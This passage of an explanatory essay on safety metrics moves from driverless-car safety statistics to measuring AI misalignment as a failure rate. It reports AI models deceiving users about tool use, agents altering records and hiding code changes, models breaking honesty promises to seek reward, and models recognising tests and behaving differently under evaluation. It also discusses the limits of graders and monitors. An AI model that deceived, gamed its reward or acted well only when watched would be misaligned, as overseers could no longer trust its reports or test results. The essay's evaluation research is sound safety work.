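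None of the three standards sets an acceptable number of deaths per mile. In 2017, a German government ethics commission proposed a threshold, holding that licensing automated vehicles is not justifiable unless they promise less harm than human driving, "a positive balance of risks". *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) reports that the German car industry adopted this positive risk balance as its main test of acceptable safety.

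People disagree about how much safer than human drivers automated cars must be. Two RAND researchers popularised the idea that 10% safer is enough. Koopman and Widen cite a study suggesting that the public might tolerate cars four or five times as safe as human drivers but would broadly accept them only if they were a hundred times as safe.

### The 275 million miles

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far cars must drive to show that they are as safe as people. In 2013, crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car's death rate is no higher, testers can apply the 3/n rule to miles instead of sorties. The distance n that the car must drive without a death is then

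n ≈ 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years.

A car ten times safer than human drivers could still fail the test. It would cause an average of 0.3 deaths in 275 million miles, so its chance of causing none is exp(−0.3), or about 74%. After one death, testers would need about 435 million miles in total. To estimate a death rate near the human one to within 20%, they would need 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot establish safety before release. Much of the evidence therefore comes from the public sharing the road with these cars before anyone knows their death rate.

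### Waymo's crash comparison

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has covered almost the RAND distance. Its latest comparison includes 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
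| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Injury in a pedestrian crash | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury in a cyclist crash | 65 | 9 | 86% |

The company takes its human baseline from police crash records and estimated mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. It includes crashes that were another driver's fault. Police receive no report of about 32% of injury crashes, so the company raises the human injury figure to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by company researchers, used the same method when the cars had driven 56.7 million miles.

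Chance cannot explain the gap in serious crashes. A fleet that had three serious crashes could plausibly have an underlying average as high as nine, but not the human baseline of 58. A fairer baseline might be lower, because the human figure includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers but doesn't know how many miles they drive. Even if such drivers had only a third as many serious crashes, the baseline would be about 19, still far above three. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the American insurers' safety institute IIHS, notes that Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily and that other companies do not, so nobody can calculate their crash rates.

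The comparison does not yet show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people, because at the national rate human drivers would cause only about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, too few for a reliable comparison. Crashes that a Waymo may not have caused also complicate the count. In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died (CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026)). Dallas is not among the five areas, but such a death would end a clean record under the RAND test whether or not the Waymo had done anything wrong.

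### School buses and closed lanes

In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars in Atlanta and Austin had driven past school buses stopped with their red lights flashing. The company reported no collisions and said it had fully installed the fix by 17 November. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the incidents reported to the federal road safety regulator happened after that date. In November 2026 the regulator opened a query into whether the fix had worked.

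Waymo had more trouble on freeways, which its crash comparison excludes. In June 2026 it recalled nearly 4,000 cars after some passed ramp-closure signs and entered construction sites (Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). On 5 November three of its cars drove into an active construction closure south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

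California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard". Waymo replied that there had been no injuries or collisions in the construction zones (Associated Press, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The company also restricted freeway driving in other states. It then issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its vehicles, one for closed freeway lanes and one because cars did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

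Crash counts leave out a car that passes a school bus without hitting a child. The officials did not need to show that Waymo's cars break these rules more often than people do, and many human drivers pass stopped school buses. Human drivers also get fined for this however good their records are, so the officials' approach isn't clearly a double standard. Waymo's cars share software, so the same mistake can recur across the fleet until somebody corrects it. The freeway ban could still do harm if passengers switch to human-driven cars that crash more often. Nobody can tell yet, because Waymo's cars have driven too few freeway miles for a comparison.

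### Fewer deaths, more dead pedestrians

Koopman and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, accept that driverless cars should be at least as safe overall as human drivers. They argue that this is not enough, because an overall figure can hide risk that has shifted to other people. In one of the hypothetical cases they published in 2024, the year before Waymo's school bus recall, total deaths fall by half but every person harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus.

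In a less extreme case, suppose a city has a million people, 800,000 of whom use cars, and everyone walks equally often. The city replaces its cars with driverless ones, which are very good at avoiding each other but worse than human drivers at noticing pedestrians after dark.

| | Human drivers | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in cars per year | 80 | 20 |
| Pedestrian deaths per year | 20 | 30 |
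| Total deaths per year | 100 | 50 |
| Yearly risk to a car user | 120 in a million | 55 in a million |
| Yearly risk to someone who never uses a car | 20 in a million | 30 in a million |

The city saves fifty lives a year, and a car user's risk falls by more than half. But the 200,000 people who never use a car are now 50% more likely to die on the road. Although they still face less risk than car users, they did not create that risk, and in Hansson's terms they are exposed to it without benefiting and perhaps without having any part in the decision. A report for the European Commission, which Koopman and Widen cite, recommends that no category of road user face more risk than before, even if the total falls.

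Koopman and Widen also consider a case about fault, in which pedestrian deaths drop by 90% but all the remaining ones happen because driverless cars roll through stop signs. A human driver who killed someone that way could not defend herself in court by pointing to the people she had not hit. They think the same should hold for a company.

They also warn that a car's good safety record may not be due to its driving software. If every driverless car has automatic emergency braking and many older cars do not, the brakes could account for the whole improvement even if the driving software makes the car less safe. *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* points out that a single faulty software update could erase a safety advantage over human drivers. Waymo's comparison pools the miles from all its software versions, so a recent decline could be hard to see.

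The evidence so far favours Waymo on pedestrian safety. Pedestrian crashes with injuries fell by more than injury crashes in general, so its cars have not made car users safer at the expense of people on foot. The published categories do not separate road workers, blind pedestrians or children at bus stops from other pedestrians, so the data cannot rule out a shift of risk onto one of those groups.

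### Safe enough for whom

Waymo uses its own approval guidelines and safety case to decide whether its cars are safe enough before it releases new software, and it does not present its crash comparison as proof that they are. Deciding before release is sensible, since crash data arrive only afterward, but it means that the company sets the threshold before the public sees the results.

Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, interviewed 50 people who develop or research self-driving cars for *How Can We Know a Self-Driving Car Is Safe?* (2021). Some offered figures such as miles driven to reassure the public, while others began with how a car makes its decisions and how anyone could check them. Stilgoe also held workshops with members of the public, who wanted to know what the cars were for. He concludes that asking "how safe is safe enough?" leads to asking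 safe enough for what and for whom. A town might accept some risk from driverless minibuses for people who cannot drive, but reject the same risk from empty robotaxis looking for customers.

The comparison also depends on what people count as a human failure. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the way blame for an accident in an automated system falls on the nearest operator, who may have had little control over what happened. The term borrows from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here a person takes the blame and protects the technology and its makers.

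In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, partly because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the software was driving. The safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. Prosecutors charged Vasquez but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was at fault, but Uber had built the system with few safeguards besides her.

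The term "human error" also affects the baseline. The RAND report repeats a common statistic that human errors cause more than 90% of crashes, which suggests that removing the human driver would remove the cause. The regulator that produced the figure had recorded the last failure in the chain of events before each crash, and warned readers not to treat it as the cause. If a driver misses a stop sign hidden by an overgrown tree, the record shows a driver's error, but a machine might miss the sign too.

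### What it costs to refuse the comparison

Anyone who rejects the comparison has to account for the people who would die as a result. In the invented city, each year of delay means fifty more deaths. The people who would have died in cars cannot campaign because they do not know who they are, but their deaths matter as much as those of the ten extra pedestrians. Waymo cites a RAND model in which releasing self-driving cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

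Protecting the worst-off group can also increase total deaths. Suppose the city could make its cars drive more slowly near pedestrians, which would keep pedestrian deaths at 20 but cause more rear-end collisions and raise deaths in cars from 20 to 35. Neither group would then be worse off than under human drivers, but 55 people would die each year instead of 50. A city could reasonably choose this, but its officials should say that they are accepting five more deaths a year for the sake of fairness.

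The defence of the comparison has its own weakness, because a lower crash rate saves lives only if the number of miles driven does not grow too much. Waymo says its cars would have to increase total driving by more than 80% before they caused a net increase in crashes. Where its cars replace human driving, that threshold is too low, because at a fifth of the human crash rate they would have to drive more than five miles for every mile they replaced before crashes increased. But where a robotaxi trip replaces a walk, any extra driving may add crashes.

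This weakness is much more serious for weapons, because an army that does not risk its own soldiers may attack more often. If autonomous weapons killed half as many civilians per strike but the army carried out three times as many strikes, civilian deaths would rise by 50%. Arkin's argument holds only if the number of strikes stays roughly the same, and testing a weapon cannot show whether it will.

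If the number did stay the same and Arkin were right about the robots, then under a ban frightened or vengeful soldiers would kill some civilians whom robots would not have killed. People who believe that killing by machine is wrong at any error rate can accept those deaths, as opponents of torture accept that refusing to torture might sometimes let people die. They would then owe the civilians' families a justification, as Arkin would owe one to the family of a conscript the robot shot.

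## Measuring AI misalignment as a failure rate

Deaths per mile make sense as a measure for cars because people rarely disagree about what counts as a crash. They disagree much more about what counts as bad behaviour in a general-purpose AI model, which may write code for one user and discuss a cancer diagnosis with the next. Researchers call a model aligned if it pursues what it ought to pursue. Developers cannot count departures from an unwritten "ought", so they specify how the model should behave and count how often it does something else.

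### Harm as an accident

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) helped establish this approach by treating harm from AI as accidents. It defines an accident as a case where a designer had an objective in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses the example of an office-cleaning robot and sorts its possible accidents by where the design went wrong. The designer might have specified the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for moving a box may knock over a vase in its way. The designer might know the right objective but be unable to check it often enough, since the robot can't ask the staff about every object it might throw away. Or the objective might be right but the robot's learning might lead to harm, as when it tries a wet mop on an electrical socket or applies office habits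 on a factory floor.

This framing turned a speculative debate about superintelligence into problems researchers could study on existing machines. Anthropic gives a similar reason for collecting cases in which AI agents altered records or hid a code change. Once researchers can point to a concrete failure, they can measure others like it and build safeguards.

Amodei and colleagues openly treated fairness, privacy, economics and policy as separate problems, and supported work on them. They also noted that public discussions often use "AI safety" to mean preventing accidents. That usage makes it easy to forget the problems they set aside. If an employer has the cleaning robot photograph the papers on employees' desks every night, and the robot does so as planned, it creates a privacy problem that would not count as an accident.

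Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, matched three of the 2016 problems with real cases. One was the Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg. Uber's managers could have reviewed how their safety operators behaved but rarely did, and federal investigators blamed the company's safety culture. In another, Netflix released customers' film ratings for a contest to improve its recommendations, and subscribers sued over the exposure of private records. In the third, a Houston cancer centre spent $62 million on an IBM system that learned from guidelines and journal articles because privacy laws kept it from patients' records. Its advice was often too general to help doctors. Raji and Dobbe concluded that the people a system affects should help set its safety requirements and need a meaningful way to dissent.

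Three hand-picked cases cannot show how common such causes are, and the IBM system fits the 2016 categories quite well, since it learned from a poor substitute for the real objective. Netflix is the stronger counterexample because the company got the better recommendations it wanted, and the harm fell on people whose privacy was not part of the objective. Amodei and colleagues came close to this point when they described avoiding side effects as a stand-in for avoiding harm to others. Dobbe has since pursued the criticism in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report.

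### The specification as a requirements document

Leveson's point that there can be no failure without a requirement also applies to AI models. OpenAI's closest equivalent to a requirements document is the Model Spec, which the company described in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as its "formal framework for model behavior".

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a report led by the philosopher Iason Gabriel, notes that AI models learn their behaviour in training rather than being programmed with it. A developer therefore can't look up where a sentence of OpenAI's Model Spec ended up in the model, and has to infer from the model's behaviour whether the training worked. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". An aircraft's compliance report, by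 contrast, would list each unmet criterion and the risk it poses.

OpenAI announced an earlier version of its Model Spec in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* and intended it to cover every reason for a model to refuse a request. On 29 October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also dropped most of the detailed rules on style. OpenAI explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

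Failures of judgment are harder to define. Suppose a user, angry at midnight, tells a model with access to her email to send the whole office a message accusing a colleague of theft. If the model had a fixed rule, such as to carry out every instruction or never to send accusations, we could tell whether it had failed. Under the five values, it has to weigh her instruction against what she will probably want in the morning, her right to make her own decisions, and the harm to the colleague. Most people would probably want the model to ask once whether she is sure. If she says yes, sensible people will disagree about what it should do next, so whether its response counts as a failure will depend on who evaluates it.

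This is not a good reason to go back to rules, because although requiring the model to obey would make failures easier to count, the model would send the email. Courts and examiners have long applied standards such as reasonable care, and developers can borrow their methods. For example, they can have several people mark the same replies and publish how often they agree. But if markers disagree about 5% of replies, a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1% may only mean that different people marked them.

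Worked examples in the specification could narrow the disagreement. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so help little with hard cases. He also thinks the new version is similar to the old one in practice. It still includes firm safety boundaries, which are easier to test than judgment.

OpenAI writes the Spec and sets those boundaries. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), developers direct their applications within the boundaries, and users direct the model within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer. This order does not include the colleague in the email example, although the value of care covers people the model's actions affect.

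Gabriel had considered whose values should count in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He distinguished between aligning a system with a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values, which can conflict. The angry user's instruction is to send the email, but it is probably in her interest to sleep on it. Gabriel also argued that developers should not simply choose the moral theory they believe is correct and build it in, because people reasonably disagree about morality and would have to live under somebody else's view. Developers should look for principles that people with different views could accept as fair. He discussed three ways to find them:

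- look for values that different moral traditions already share, perhaps human rights;
- ask what people would choose if they did not know their own position in society;
- combine people's actual views through voting or another democratic procedure.

Someone who did not know whether she would be the user or the colleague would want at least a pause before the email went out. These methods can conflict, since a majority may vote to violate a minority's rights, so somebody still has to choose between them. But each could give people outside the company a reason to accept a specification, which a low failure rate cannot do. OpenAI publishes the Spec and a log of changes, so outsiders can at least read the standard and object to it.

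### From a specification to a rate

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a method OpenAI developed to forecast how often a new model will misbehave.

1. The researchers list the kinds of misbehaviour to count. For the model GPT-5.4 there were 20, including sexual content and deceiving the user about the use of tools.
2. They take a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model then writes the next reply.
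3. Another AI model, the grader, reads each new reply and decides whether it is an example of the misbehaviour, following a fixed prompt for each kind.
4. The researchers report the result as a rate per 100,000 replies.
5. After release, they run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rate with their forecast.

The fifth step makes the forecast falsifiable, and one forecast was badly wrong. Some models used their web browser as a calculator while behaving as if they had searched for something. The researchers expected GPT-5.4 to do this 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the rate in real use was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

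For types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases. An older method based on deliberately difficult prompts was right in 7. But on average, the simulation's forecasts were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Simulation was most useful when a new model behaved differently from the last, which is when a developer most needs a warning.

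Anthropic relies on a different method, the automated behavioural audit. One AI model plays the user and supplies any tool results, and another scores the transcript. Anthropic's public tool Petri works this way. Anthropic reports separate results for behaviours including cooperation with misuse, inappropriate refusals to cooperate and misleading users. According to the summary *Automated Behavioral Audit*, the model Claude Mythos Preview scored about 1.4 for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best.

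Such a score is less informative than a rate. If it is an average over transcripts, a model could get 1.4 by scoring 2 in 40% of them and 1 in the rest, which would mean minor problems are common. It could also get 1.4 by scoring 10 in about 4% of transcripts and 1 in the rest, which would be alarming.

The audit is more useful for comparing models. Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on the audit, then reported a slight regression in the system card for Mythos 5.1, the document describing that model's safety tests. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the card, puts Mythos 5.1 slightly below Opus 5 but ahead of Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. Without a common test, nobody could have detected so small a change, and the company could have called each new model its safest yet. OpenAI also compares its models this way. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal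 coding tasks, it found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, Sol.

Graders' mistakes distort low failure rates more than high ones. If a model misbehaves in 10 out of 100,000 replies, a grader that catches nine of those but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 acceptable replies will flag about 109 replies in total. If misbehaviour doubled, the total would rise to about 118, so the developer would see an increase of only 8%.

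A grader may also miss failures because it has the same flaws as the model it grades. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 to grade later models in the GPT-5 series. If all of these models classify some kind of flattery as polite, the grader will record no failures of that kind. Similarly, a targeting classifier gets a perfect score if it repeats the errors in its ground truth.

### One in 100,000

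A failure rate of one in 100,000 produces 10,000 failures over a billion conversations. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the failures are. Ten thousand clumsy jokes matter much less than ten thousand cases of a model encouraging someone to stop taking their medicine.

The rate also depends on whether failures are counted per action or per task, just as the choice of unit mattered for drones. An AI agent may take hundreds of actions to complete one coding task. At one failure per 100,000 actions, a task of 500 actions has about a 1 in 200 chance of including a failure. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI noted that models that persist at long tasks have more opportunities to do something unwanted. Limited use of one such model inside the company had revealed kinds of failure that the tests before release had missed. OpenAI paused access and used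 the failures to design new tests.

Serious failures may be too rare for a sample to contain any. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including such a failure, but a billion conversations would include about 100. By the rule of three, a million conversations without a failure are compatible with up to 3,000 failures in a billion. Anthropic likewise writes that reliably identifying the most concerning behaviours before release "remains challenging".

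These calculations assume that failures are independent. But copies of an AI model share their flaws, as Waymo's cars do, so a request that makes one copy fail will tend to make the others fail too.

If the 10,000 failures expected in a billion conversations were independent, the actual number would almost always be between 9,800 and 10,200. But suppose each failure comes from a flaw that affects 1,000 similar conversations, such as a wrong dose for a particular drug. The average would still be 10,000 failures, from about ten flaws, but there could easily be as few as four flaws or as many as 17, causing anywhere from 4,000 to 17,000 failures. If news coverage leads people to ask about the drug a hundred times as often, that one flaw will cause 100,000 failures.

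Shared flaws also make a backup, the usual engineering remedy, less effective. A second copy of the same model would probably approve the wrong dose. A model from another company may help less than hoped. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the errors of larger models increasingly coincide. But a developer can correct the dose for every user at once.

### Tests that a model can recognise

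Missile designers need to worry only about whether test conditions are physically like those of war, because a missile can't distinguish between the two. An AI model may be able to distinguish a test from real use. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copies classified about 99% or more of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of those from real conversations. They seem to have recognized most of the tests from obvious signs such as exam-style questions.

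Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 1,000 replies when it classifies a conversation as real, and never when it classifies it as a test. If it correctly classifies 99% of tests, it will misbehave in one of every 100,000 test replies. If it misclassifies 5% of real conversations as tests, it will misbehave in 95 of every 100,000 real replies. More testing of the same kind would estimate the misbehaviour rate in tests more precisely, but it would not measure the much higher rate in real conversations.

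The example assumes the worst case, since a model that can identify a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, or may behave the same way even if it does. In tests for scheming, which means covertly pursuing its own goals, about 27% of the time GPT-5.2 mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be in a test, compared with about 0.02% of the time in real use.

The simulated conversations start from real messages, so they resemble real use much more closely. The copies classified about 5% of them as tests, the same share as for real conversations. That is a good reason to prefer simulation for estimating everyday rates, but simulation can't replace tests of dangerous situations that users seldom create.

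OpenAI acknowledges in the system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model's ability to recognize tests limits what its alignment results can show. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to Astra, concluded that its own tests had lost much of their value for the same reason, according to Transformer, a publication about AI.

### Inconsistent errors and wrong goals

Two models can have the same failure rate for very different reasons. One may slip at random, while the other reliably does the wrong thing in certain cases. Hägele and colleagues separate these with a formula from statistics:

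error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ when it repeats the same task. If a model succeeds 80% of the time on every task, its squared bias is 0.2², or 0.04, and its variance is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. These add up to its failure rate of 0.20, so variance accounts for 80% of its error. The table compares this model with one that fails equally often but always on the same tasks.

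| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Results on ten tasks | Succeeds 80% of the time on each | Always succeeds on eight and always fails on two |
| Failure rate | 20% | 20% |
| Share of error due to inconsistency | 80% | 0% |
| Failure rate if the majority of five attempts decides | about 6% | 20% |

Repetition helps model A because its errors mostly cancel out, but model B gives the same wrong answer all five times. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this pattern by averaging repeated answers from a real model, which reduced variance but left bias unchanged. They note that averaging is often impractical for agents, because an agent that has deleted a file can't undo the deletion to combine several attempts.

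They found that inconsistency caused a larger share of models' errors the longer the models reasoned or acted. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones. They infer that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to steadily pursue a wrong goal.

The experiments don't fully support that conclusion. The main models tested, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o3-mini, date from 2025, and most of the tasks had a known right answer. Inconsistent results also don't rule out a consistent goal, because a system could pursue the same goal in different ways, as a burglar might try a different window every night.

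Hägele and colleagues also divide bias into two parts. The first is the gap between what a model does and the objective its developers trained it on, and the second is the gap between that objective and what the developers wanted. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks, but worry that it could become the main source of error as models get better at pursuing whatever objective they have. Neither part covers the gap between what the developers wanted and what they should have wanted.

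Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took twelve measures from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on research and customer service tasks. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions and made some of the agents' tools fail. The newer models completed more tasks and broke fewer rules, but overall reliability had improved only slightly in two years. Many still gave different results on identical runs or did worse when an instruction was reworded.

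For each task, Rabanser and colleagues measure the consistency of outcomes as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Model A in the table would score 0.36, and model B would get a perfect 1, because always failing is as consistent as always succeeding. They leave value alignment out of their study but warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its users don't share. They also keep safety out of their overall score, so that good results elsewhere cannot offset a rare disaster.

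Their work also depended on the answer key. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the customer service benchmark, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. On those, the agents looked better at judging their own chances of success, partly because an agent that was confident and correct was no longer marked wrong.

### Honest when honesty is rewarded

A model can also have a low failure rate because its goal only happens to match the specification. Developers train many models with an automatic grader that rewards good answers. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model whose goal is a high score will behave the same as one whose goal is to do what they intend.

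Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, devised a way to tell them apart. They further trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest with a supervisor.

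The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in training. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, but only 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The early version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively, so its behaviour depended much less on what it believed about the grader. This suggests that training had strengthened the habit of following the reward.

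The researchers first checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a particular authority, and it correctly identified that authority. But the o3 versions had not gone through safety training, so the figures don't describe the product people used. The experiments also covered only coding tasks, and the invented documents may have changed other beliefs.

A test whose grader seemed to reward honesty would have measured the late model's failure rate at 9%, without showing that the rate might be 87% if the model held a different belief about what the grader rewarded. Højmark and colleagues warn that reward-seeking models may do well on alignment tests for this reason. But they established the problem by comparing failure rates, so counting failures can reveal something about a system's goals, contrary to what some critics think.

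The experiment did not test whether the developers' wishes were good. In some versions, the invented documents described OpenAI's leadership demanding that programmers use double quotation marks instead of single ones. A model that followed the leadership was acting as its developers intended, as it would have been if the demand had been cruel.

### A specification that is wrong

A hypothetical welfare office buys a chatbot to answer questions about benefits. Its specification requires accurate answers about payments but forbids mentioning the right to appeal unless a claimant asks. Many claimants don't know they can appeal, so they don't ask. Testers run 300,000 conversations, find no departures from the specification, and report with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 100,000. The figure is correct, but it excludes claimants who lost money they were entitled to, because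 the chatbot followed its specification in those cases.

Making the chatbot more consistent, or stopping it from seeking rewards, would not help these claimants, because the chatbot would only follow the instruction in more cases. The office also might not learn of the problem after release. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how AI models can search users' responses for signs of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to list. This improves on a fixed list of failures, but it works best for harms that users notice, and a claimant who has never heard of appeals does not know there is anything to complain about.

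The office could still make the testing useful by changing what counts as a failure. If the specification required the chatbot to tell every refused claimant about the right to appeal, the same testers could count how often it failed to. But somebody would first have to object to the original wording. Under Raji and Dobbe's proposal, claimants would have a say in the requirements before testing began. A claimants' group could read the specification and find the sentence about appeals in a few minutes, without running any tests.

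## Safety cases and risk thresholds at AI companies

A low failure rate cannot by itself justify releasing an AI model. The developer also has to argue that its testers counted the right failures and that the remaining risk is low enough to accept. Engineers in older industries set out this reasoning in a safety case, the kind of structured argument that driverless car developers write to meet the UL 4600 safety standard.

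### Claim, argument and evidence

Suppose a manufacturer claims that a lift is safe enough for a hospital. Its evidence is a series of strength tests on the lift's four cables. Its argument is that any one cable can hold a full lift, so the lift will fall only if all four break at once. A critic can now attack a particular step by pointing out that all four cables hang in the same damp shaft, so rust could weaken them together, and that tests on new cables would not reveal this.

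The case also has to specify where and how people will use the system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI, quotes a common definition that limits the claim to "a given application in a given operating environment". The same lift would need a new case if its owner moved it to a mine.

British nuclear regulators began to require such arguments after a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957. In 1988 explosions on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people, and Lord Cullen, the judge who investigated, recommended that every offshore operator submit a safety case. British military aviation and European air traffic control also adopted safety cases, though regulators still approve airliners mainly against detailed rules. An inspector with a list of rules tends to check only the dangers the rule-writers anticipated. A safety case makes the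 operator, who usually knows the equipment better, responsible for finding dangers the rules missed.

### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Helmand province in Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had touched an exposed pipe heated to about 400 degrees. The danger came from design choices and modifications that began in the 1960s.

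BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew up the Nimrod's safety case, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of a government inquiry. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the inquiry's conclusions that the safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish" and that careful work would have prevented the loss of the aircraft.

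Charles Haddon-Cave, by then a judge, described what had gone wrong with the Nimrod safety case in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had helped to write the case, and very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation. It did not properly deal with 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, and did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in a bay where fuel ran close to hot pipes.

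The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. That record was real evidence, but much of it came from younger aircraft that flew less demanding missions. It also included fuel leaks, which people had come to regard as normal.

Haddon-Cave still called safety cases invaluable. He wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would look for dangers instead of defending a conclusion. He also wanted the military to write them itself, with the people who flew and maintained the aircraft, and to keep them short. Lord Cullen had found similar faults in railway safety cases after the Ladbroke Grove train crash of 1999. Auditors tended to follow paper trails without checking what happened in practice.

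### How AI developers argue

In 2024 the British government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, began developing safety cases for AI. That November, researchers from the institute and elsewhere published a template for arguing that a model cannot do serious harm through cyberattacks. The developer lists the ways an attacker might use the model and designs tasks to represent them. The developer then shows that the model fails these tasks even with good tools, so the argument no longer works once a model can do them.

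*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) names four components of a safety case: an objective, a scope, an argument and evidence. The objective must concern outcomes, so a developer cannot complete its case just by showing that it followed a standard or used the best available tests, because a system can be dangerous even if the developer did both.

Anthropic publishes arguments of this kind in its risk reports. One part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which appeared in August, concerns the danger that a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe in a high-stakes setting, such as an AI company that uses it to train its successors. Leaving aside claims about monitoring and other safeguards, the argument has these steps:

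1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about would cause little expected harm.
3. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
4. Severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and that Anthropic has missed, would cause little expected harm.
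5. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways that harm could come about.
6. The risk that somebody has deliberately made a model misaligned is low.

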